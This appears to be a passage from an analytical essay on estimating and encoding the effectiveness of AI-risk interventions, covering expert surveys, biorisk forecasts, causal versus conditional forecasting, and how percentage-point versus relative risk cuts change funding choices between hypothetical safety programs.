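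Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main formula implies that society should spend nothing on reducing existential risk until it reaches a certain level of wealth. But over the last century, the hazard and spending on safety have arguably risen together. They therefore also try a formula in which the first spending on safety has an infinite marginal effect. Spending then starts small and grows smoothly, and the long-run results barely change.

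The per-doubling curve implies that the first dollar of dedicated safety spending has an infinite effect, which is hard to believe, and that the risk exceeds 100% if past effort was close enough to zero. A modeler can avoid both problems by replacing E/E₀ with (E + m)/(E₀ + m), where m is the safety work that companies would do for ordinary commercial reasons. The first dollar then has a finite effect, and the substitution hardly changes the curve once E is much larger than m.

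For very large budgets, the main question is whether risk has a floor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how a curve without a floor could arise from redundant safeguards. If each safeguard fails independently with probability b, then all n fail with probability bⁿ, which falls exponentially toward zero as n grows. But if the safeguards share a cause of failure, the joint failure rate can level off above zero, as in the earlier example, where it never fell below 1%. A floor like Jones's represents this case better, although work on the common cause could lower the floor.

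## Where effectiveness estimates come from

Modelers have no AI catastrophes to compare under different policies, so they estimate an intervention's effect from expert judgment, analogies with other dangers, and evidence about steps that would come before a catastrophe.

Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or records of past incidents. They also see the growing use of expert judgment as partly a way to make up for tests that don't measure what a risk model needs. For example, a test may show that an AI system can find flaws in software, when the risk model needs an estimate of how often criminals using that system would break into a defended company.

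### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons. The three rounds were in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For every risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for business as usual and once for "pragmatic mitigations".

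The experts read a one-sentence description of the mitigations as "pragmatic and cost-effective" and had to fill in the details themselves. In the written comments, one expert imagined controls on computing power, mandatory tests before deployment and incident reporting. Another expected much of the benefit to come from slower AI progress. A third suggested that developers could found a mutual insurance company and use it to police each other.

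The description also assumes part of the answer, since calling the efforts cost-effective implies that they reduce harm. The drop in estimated harm for each of the 24 risks is therefore weak evidence that real policies would work.

These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the four risks with the largest falls that Saeri and colleagues single out:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Percentage-point cut | Relative reduction |
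|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |

Misalignment has the smallest reduction in percentage points but the second-largest relative reduction, so its priority for a funder who wants to work where mitigation achieves most depends on which measure they use. The published figures with mitigations are rounded to whole percentages, so the gaps between the relative reductions of 43%, 44% and 47% could be due to rounding. Competitive dynamics has the largest relative reduction regardless of rounding.

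Saeri and colleagues caution that higher risks have more room to fall, and this applies to all of these cuts. If mitigations removed 45% of every risk, a 20% risk would fall by 9 percentage points and a 10% risk by 4.5.

The survey had no question about which mitigations would work, so a modeler can't use 9.5 points as the effect of any particular program. Adding the four cuts to get 36 points would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

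### Biological risk with and without safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, described its safeguards more precisely. The researchers surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then gave new estimates under various assumptions about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

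The institute's announcement of the results, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesize live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same AI ability, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The first safeguard requires developers to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The second requires synthetic DNA and RNA sellers in major economies to screen their customers and orders.

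The effect of the safeguards is the difference between the second and third rows, because AI's abilities are the same in both. Comparing the third row with the first would wrongly suggest that the safeguards raise the risk from 0.3% to 0.4%. The safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which is 68% of the total risk without them and 89% of the 0.95 points that AI added. A modeler who quotes a relative reduction therefore has to say whether it applies to the whole risk or only to AI's contribution.

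The 0.85 points apply only if AI gains this ability. A modeler who thinks there is a 40% chance of that should count 0.34 points, plus whatever the safeguards achieve otherwise. The assumption makes most sense as a claim about what the models could do without restrictions, because a safeguard that worked perfectly would stop AI from enabling anyone.

Subtracting one median from another also doesn't give the typical expert's estimate of the effect. Suppose one expert expects the safeguards to lower the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, another from 1.25% to 1.15%, and a third from 5% to 0.1%. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the study, and differ by 0.85 percentage points. But the median cut is 0.1 points, and the average cut, which is the expected effect, is 1.7 points.

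### Evidence from earlier steps

Modelers can estimate some of the missing numbers by analogy. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the probability that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. For events with no precedent, Righetti drew on comparable events in other fields, along with case studies of bioterrorism, a forecasting survey and interviews. The model has six parameters, including how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic.

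One scenario assumes that AI enables a further 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesize influenza and also helps attackers plan. Righetti estimates that this would raise the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. Five superforecasters and six experts who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI's help and 0.6% with it. A safeguard that removed all of AI's help would cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points on Righetti's figures and 0.5 on the reviewers'. The relative reductions are almost the same, at 85% and 83%.

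That agreement is modest evidence, since the reviewers were commenting on Righetti's model and may have stayed close to its numbers. The uncertainty around each estimate is also much larger than the difference between the estimates. Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk is 0.15% to 13%.

Experiments can test some of the earlier steps directly. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use LLMs. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 5.2% of the novices with LLMs completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant.

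Parry and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict these results. Their median forecasts were 27% with LLMs and 12% without. Most of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the results, and their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with LLMs and 5% without. They put the outbreak risk at 0.7% in that case, compared with 0.3% if LLMs still gave no large advantage. If removing the whole advantage would bring the risk back down to 0.3%, a safeguard that did so would reduce novices' success rate by 80% but the risk by only 57%. Modelers therefore have to combine an experiment on one step with a judgment about the rest of the path to catastrophe.

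Experts have erred in both directions about these steps. The forecasters expected LLMs to help novices far more than they did. But most experts in the study by Williams and colleagues thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, and OpenAI's o3 model matched one by April 2025. A modeler can't correct for both errors by scaling every estimate in the same direction. The laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, so its result may not hold for the much more capable models of late 2026.

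The virology test also allows a rough check on conditional forecasts. Before the result was known, the median expert forecast that AI with this ability would raise the epidemic risk to 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel some months after the o3 result, the median was still 0.3%, even though their definition also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is loose because the two panels were different and some members of the second may not have known about the test. Still, conditional forecasts can be a poor guide to what forecasters believe once the condition is met.

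### Forecasts and effects

A policy is evidence about the conditions that led to it, like the phishing filter in the earlier example. Computer scientists therefore distinguish P(catastrophe | policy), the risk given that a policy passes, from P(catastrophe | do(policy)), the risk if someone puts it in place regardless of circumstances. Modelers need the second probability to estimate the policy's effect.

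Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or calm. An AI treaty would halve the risk in either case, but governments are much more likely to adopt it if they can see the danger:

| World | Risk without the treaty | Risk with the treaty | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30% | 15% | 80% |
| Calm | 5% | 2.5% | 20% |

If the treaty passes, there is an 80% chance that the world is dangerous. If it fails, there is only a 20% chance. A well-informed forecaster would therefore give these two estimates:

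Risk if the treaty passes: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 12.5%

Risk if the treaty fails: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who subtracts one from the other will conclude that the treaty raises the risk by 2.5 points. To find its effect, the modeler has to keep the mix of worlds the same in both calculations:

Risk with the treaty in every world: 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 2.5% = 8.75%

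Risk without it in any world: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

The treaty halves the risk, as it should.

The bias can also make a policy look too good. Suppose governments can agree on a treaty only when relations are calm, and so adopt it in 80% of calm worlds and 20% of dangerous ones. The forecast risk is then 5% if the treaty passes and 25% if it fails, an apparent reduction of 80%. Even a treaty that had no effect would seem to cut the risk from 25% to 10%.

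Using an ordinary forecast as the baseline counts part of the treaty's benefit twice. In the original example, the treaty has a 50% chance of passing, so the overall risk is 11.25%. A modeler who halves that figure gets a cut of 5.6 percentage points instead of 8.75.

The most direct solution is to ask forecasters for the risk with and without the policy in each kind of world, and average both sets of answers with the same weights. This works only if the modeler has identified the main conditions that affect both adoption and risk. Alternatively, the question can specify that the policy passes or fails for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a legislator missing a close vote because of a delayed flight.

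The biological risk study dealt with one important condition of this kind by holding AI's abilities fixed. Governments might well adopt safeguards because AI had become dangerous, and if the study had let AI's abilities vary, this would have made the safeguards look harmful. But experts may still have taken mandatory screening in every major economy as a sign of unusually good international cooperation. The 58% reduction for competitive dynamics in the Delphi study could partly reflect a similar inference. Companies and governments are more likely to make a serious effort on safety when they compete less intensely, and the experts may have pictured such a world.

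### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk from large ones, but AI has no comparable theory. The third is personal judgment, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

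In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's record on other questions can't show who is right about a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But such cases affect average scores so little that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

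They also object on political grounds that a government owes a justification to the people it restricts, and that a controversial guess isn't good enough. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

An effectiveness estimate depends on two doubtful probabilities, the risk with the intervention and the risk without it, but some of the error can cancel. If a forecaster overstates every risk tenfold, a program that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.8% will appear to lower it from 10% to 8%. The estimated percentage-point reduction is then ten times too large, but the estimated relative reduction of 20% is correct. Errors about how well the program works don't cancel in this way.

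In a comment on the essay, a reader adds that policy requires estimating cause and effect, and that AI has no clear baseline without mitigation because companies already try to make their products controllable. This is a good reason not to use "no safety work" as the baseline, but it doesn't rule out comparing a new law with what companies would do without it.

Jackson and colleagues accept that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against outcomes the way insurers check flood models against flood records. But they argue that risk models are meant to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, and that waiting for the outcomes would defeat that purpose. They also think the evidence a model needs depends on how it is used. Enforcing a legal limit on risk may call for cautious upper estimates, while choosing which safeguard to work on first may need only a ranking that several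 models agree on.

This is a good answer for a funder with a fixed safety budget who must choose between programs, as long as the models don't all depend on the same experts or assumptions. It is less useful for the restrictions that worry Narayanan and Kapoor most, because a ranking doesn't establish whether even the best option is worth its cost. Suppose a restriction would cost $100 billion and cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 trillion. The restriction pays for itself only if the baseline risk is above 0.5%. Its expected benefit is $600 billion at the AI experts' estimate of 3%, but only $76 billion at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

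But people who refuse to use probabilities still have to judge a policy's effect. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader objected that this confidence is hard to reconcile with their skepticism about forecasts, and argued that governments should also check whether their policies would be adequate if the risk is high.

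Both sides want forecasters to show their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor ask them to publish the process and evidence behind each number, and Jackson and colleagues recommend testing how much a model's results change when its uncertain inputs vary. Readers can do this with Righetti's model, which is available online. A critic who thinks that far fewer people would attempt an attack can change that parameter and see how the estimated risk changes.

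## How the choice of encoding changes a decision

Anyone who changes the baseline in someone else's model also has to decide what happens to the program's effect. The program in the three-step example lowers a 10% risk to 8%. To apply that result at another baseline, a modeler can hold constant the percentage-point cut, the relative cut, the odds ratio, or the proportional rise in the probability of survival (from 90% to 92%, a rise of 2.2%). All four agree at 10%, but they diverge at other baselines:

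| What stays constant | Baseline 1% | Baseline 10% | Baseline 40% | Baseline 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-point cut | Impossible (−1%) | 8% | 38% | 88% |
| 20% relative cut | 0.8% | 8% | 32% | 72% |
| Odds ratio of 0.783 | 0.78% | 8% | 34.3% | 87.6% |
| 2.2% rise in survival | Impossible (−1.2%) | 8% | 38.7% | 89.8% |

At a 1% baseline, a 2-point cut is impossible because it would make the risk negative. A 2.2% rise in survival is also impossible, because survival starts at 99% and can rise by only about 1%. The relative cut and the odds ratio give nearly the same result, as they do for any rare event.

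At a 90% baseline risk, the relative cut removes 18 points, about 80 times as much as the proportional rise in survival, which removes 0.2. The relative cut scales with the baseline risk, while the rise in survival scales with the baseline chance of survival, which is only 10% here. The odds ratio removes the most points near a 50% risk and about as many at 90% as at 10%, so its effect here is close to the 2-point cut in the last column.

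A model can encode an intervention's effect as an amount subtracted from a probability, a proportional cut, or a new value. Estimates that multiply a probability of success by an impact make this choice when they define the impact, while a modeler who changes a conditional probability has to make it for that step. Suppose research lowers the probability of misalignment from 0.4 to 0.32, but a critic starts from 0.12, which gives a total risk of 3%. Subtracting 0.08 lowers the critic's total to 1%, cutting the probability by a fifth lowers it to 2.4%, and entering 0.32 raises it to 8%, which would mean the research had made AI more dangerous.

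In medicine, data can sometimes show which measure of a treatment's effect stays constant across groups of patients. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) discusses drugs for high blood pressure that cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40% in two groups, from 20% to 12% in one and from 1.5% to 0.9% in the other. A doctor who subtracted the first group's 8 percentage points from the second group's 1.5% would get a negative risk.

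### How far apart the baselines are

Reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI disagreed widely about the baseline risk. The choice of encoding would matter little if everyone put it near 10%. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to estimate each of the six steps and the total risk by 2070, and Carlsmith published twelve of their reviews, dated 2021 to 2023, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* One of the earlier reviews is Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021).

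Thorstad's estimate was 0.00002%. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gave more than 77%, nearly four million times as high. An anonymous computer scientist gave less than 0.001%. The other nine answers were 0.4%, 0.5%, 2%, 2%, 3.5%, 9%, 12%, 30% and 65%.

Half of these reviewers put the risk at 2% or less, so a 2-point cut would bring their estimates to zero or below. At a baseline risk of 77%, the same program could remove 0.5, 2 or 15.4 percentage points, depending on whether the modeler holds constant the proportional rise in the chance of survival, the percentage-point cut in risk or the proportional cut in risk.

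The reviews are several years old, but public estimates still vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that anyone giving such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40% and 60% from an audience at Harvard, about ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The audience was self-selected, and the question was worded slightly differently.

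Experts and superforecasters agree more about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. A 20% relative cut lowers the experts' figure by 12.4 percentage points and the superforecasters' by 14, so a funder who cares about events of this size hardly needs to know which group is right.

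### A choice between two programs

Suppose a funder must choose between two programs that would each cost its entire $100 million budget. Program A is an emergency shutdown system that would stop a fifth of AI takeovers, a 20% relative cut. Program B would keep AI systems out of military command networks, and its sponsors claim a 3-percentage-point cut.

A removes 0.2 × p₀ and B removes 0.03, so the two are equal when p₀ is 0.03 / 0.2, or 15%. B is better below that baseline and A is better above it. For five of Carlsmith's reviewers, the cuts would be:

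| Reviewer | Baseline | Cut from A | Cut from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 2% | 0.4 points | 2 points (all the risk) |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | 1.8 points | 3 points |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | 2.4 points | 3 points |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | 6 points | 3 points |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | 13 points | 3 points |

By this calculation, nine of the twelve reviewers should choose B. But six of those nine put the total risk below 3%, so for them the calculation implies that protecting military networks would make AI takeover impossible. Those six have good reason to doubt the 3-point figure before acting on it.

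A funder who gives all twelve reviewers equal weight should choose A, even though B is the better choice under most of their individual estimates. If Soares's estimate is exactly 77%, the average is 16.8%, and A's expected cut is 3.4 points. B's is 1.9 points, because B cannot remove more risk than a reviewer estimates there to be. B cuts more risk than A at the median estimate of 2.75%, but expected cuts depend on the average.

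This result assumes that A works equally well whichever reviewer is right. That is often false when alignment difficulty drives both the risk and the program's effect. The result also depends on the two most worried reviewers, Soares and Kokotajlo. Without them, A is expected to cut the risk by 1.2 points and B by 1.7.

The 15% break-even point exists only because the two claims are encoded differently. Suppose instead that B's relative cut stays constant across baselines. If B's sponsors had a 10% baseline in mind when they estimated 3 points, that cut is 30%, and B beats A at every baseline. If they had a 30% baseline in mind, the cut is 10%, and A beats B at every baseline. A funder who knows only the 3-point figure cannot tell which case applies.

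### Larger budgets and existing programs

The break-even baseline also changes with the budget, because it depends on how each program's effect grows with spending. Suppose the funder has $300 million and must spend it all on A or all on B. If each $100 million spent on A stops a fifth of the remaining takeovers, A removes 48.8% of the risk. If each $100 million spent on B removes 3 percentage points, B removes 9 points, and the break-even baseline rises to 18.4%. But most of the benefit of protecting military networks may come from the first $100 million. If tripling B's budget only doubles its reduction to 6 points, the break-even baseline falls to 12.3%.

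Suppose that a licensing system, program C, has already halved the risk before the $100 million budget is spent. A's cut in points is then half as large, but the effect on B's cut depends on which takeovers licensing prevents.

| Situation | Baseline without any program above which A is better |
|---|---|
| No licensing | 15% |
| Licensing halves the risk, and B still removes 3 points | 30% |
| Licensing halves the risk and also halves B's cut | 15% |
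| Licensing already prevents every takeover that A would stop | None: B is always better |

In the second row, a funder who says "the risk is 20%" has to specify whether that figure includes the effect of licensing. If it doesn't, licensing has lowered the risk to 10%, and B removes more risk than A (3 percentage points versus 2). If it does, A removes more (4 points versus 3).

### Matching the encoding to the mechanism

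*Shall we count the living or the dead?* argues that the main reason to choose a measure of effect should be that it stays constant between groups. In its example, the choice could change a medical decision. A study in Israel found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. If the same ratio applies to a patient whose risk is already 1%, the vaccine raises that risk to 3.2%, and a doctor might advise against it. But the data also fit a vaccine that causes myocarditis in about 27 of every million people who would otherwise avoid it. On that assumption, the patient's risk rises only to about 1.003%, an increase roughly 800 times smaller.

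The second assumption is more plausible because it fits a simple mechanism, in which a few people have a trait that makes them react to the vaccine regardless of their other risks. Modelers of AI risk can look for a mechanism in the same way. A relative cut suits Program A because its shutdown system works no matter how a takeover begins.

*Shall we count the living or the dead?* argues for relative cuts but does not extend the argument to deaths from all causes, because no single treatment protects a patient from everything. Similarly, a relative cut suits the risk of AI takeover better than total existential risk, because a shutdown system for AI would not stop people from releasing an engineered pandemic.

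Program B closes one route to takeover. Modeling B as a constant cut of 3 percentage points makes sense if people agree that this route adds 3 points of risk and disagree only about the other routes. A reviewer who puts the total risk at 2% must also disagree about this route, and needs a smaller cut for B.

If a takeover could also happen by another route in the same future, and the routes are independent, closing a 3% route multiplies the probability of survival by 1/0.97. This lowers the risk by 2.8 points at a 10% baseline but only 0.3 points at 90%. With this encoding, the break-even baseline between A and B moves from 15% to 13.4%, so only funders whose baseline falls between those figures would need to settle which version is right.

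A mechanism that would keep the odds ratio constant is harder to find. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* shows that if a treatment has an effect, matching groups on the factors that determine how people respond to it makes their odds ratios equal only when every other effect measure is equal too. In practice, making the odds ratios equal requires accounting for every cause of the outcome. The odds ratio is still useful as a second encoding because it never produces a probability below 0 or above 1.

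Colnet and colleagues make a partly opposing case for percentage points. Among measures whose overall value is a weighted average of the subgroup values, they find that only the risk difference (the change in percentage points) can in general separate a treatment's effect from the baseline, both within subgroups and overall. For yes-or-no outcomes such as catastrophe, this separation is possible only at some baselines. But percentage-point cuts average correctly across scenarios, unlike relative cuts, as the earlier examples showed.

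### What to report

A sponsor should report the baseline at which someone judged the effect and the exact question that person was asked, because wording can greatly change a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts' median date for advanced AI shifted by more than 69 years when the survey question was about the automation of labor instead of AI that can do most jobs as well as a typical human.

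The report should also give the effect in both percentage points and relative terms, and label each clearly. Colnet and colleagues cite experiments in which doctors' willingness to prescribe a treatment depended on the scale used to describe its benefit. By the reasoning in Reflective altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a reader who mistakes a relative reduction for percentage points overstates the effect tenfold when the baseline risk is 10% and fiftyfold when it is 2%.

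The sponsor or funder should then convert each effect to a second encoding and check whether the ranking changes. Suppose experts judged both programs at a 10% baseline, where A lowers the risk to 8% and B lowers it to 7%. Each effect could stay constant either in points or as a share:

| A's constant effect | B's constant effect | Better program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 points | B at every baseline above 2% |
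| 20% | 30% | B at every baseline |
| 20% | 3 points | B below 15%, A above |
| 2 points | 30% | A below 6.7%, B above |

In the first row, either program would remove the entire risk at baselines of 2% or less. B is better in every row if the baseline is between 6.7% and 15%, so a funder whose baseline is in that range can choose B without knowing which encoding is right. Only two of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, Nanda and Levinstein, gave totals in that range. The other ten would have to decide which mechanism they believe.

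A useful report on program A could therefore be short: "Program A lowers the risk of AI takeover by 2070 from 10% to 8%, because it stops a fifth of takeovers, however they begin. It removes less risk than program B if the baseline risk is between 6.7% and 15%. Outside that range, the ranking depends on whether each program removes a fixed number of percentage points or a fixed share of the risk."

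### Simple encodings and detailed ones

When data are thin, there are good reasons to use a single relative cut with a stated baseline. One is that multiplying a long chain of probabilities can bias the result downward, as Carlsmith warned. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, said in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he was surprised his answers for the six steps multiplied to only 0.4%, since he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. He thought this bias might be part of the reason. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he worried about the same bias.

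If a program cuts the probability of one step in the chain by a fifth, Garfinkel's estimates for the steps imply that it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points. If he had instead guessed a total risk of 2% directly, the same one-fifth cut would lower it by 0.4 percentage points. A funder who only ranks programs by their relative cuts in risk can ignore this fivefold difference.

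Detailed models are more useful when people have different reasons for their baselines. Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the total risk at 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance that the relevant kind of AI would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance that misaligned systems would then cause serious damage. The engineer put the first chance at 90% and the second at 10%, expecting early accidents to prompt people to correct the problem. If a program improved the response to such accidents until the chance of serious damage was 10%, it would remove about nine tenths of the risk by Wallace's estimates and none by the engineer's.

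A funder who looks only at totals can choose the wrong program. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's questions to 21 superforecasters, whose combined estimate of the total was 1%, compared with 5% in Carlsmith's original report. The superforecasters gave a 58% chance that alignment would be hard, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. Much of their optimism came from a later step, where they gave a 5% chance that serious failures would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, while Carlsmith gave 40%. From the totals alone, a funder might wrongly conclude that the superforecasters expected alignment to be easier than Carlsmith did.

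These differences matter little to a funder choosing between two similar alignment programs, but they can determine whether the funder chooses alignment research or emergency response.
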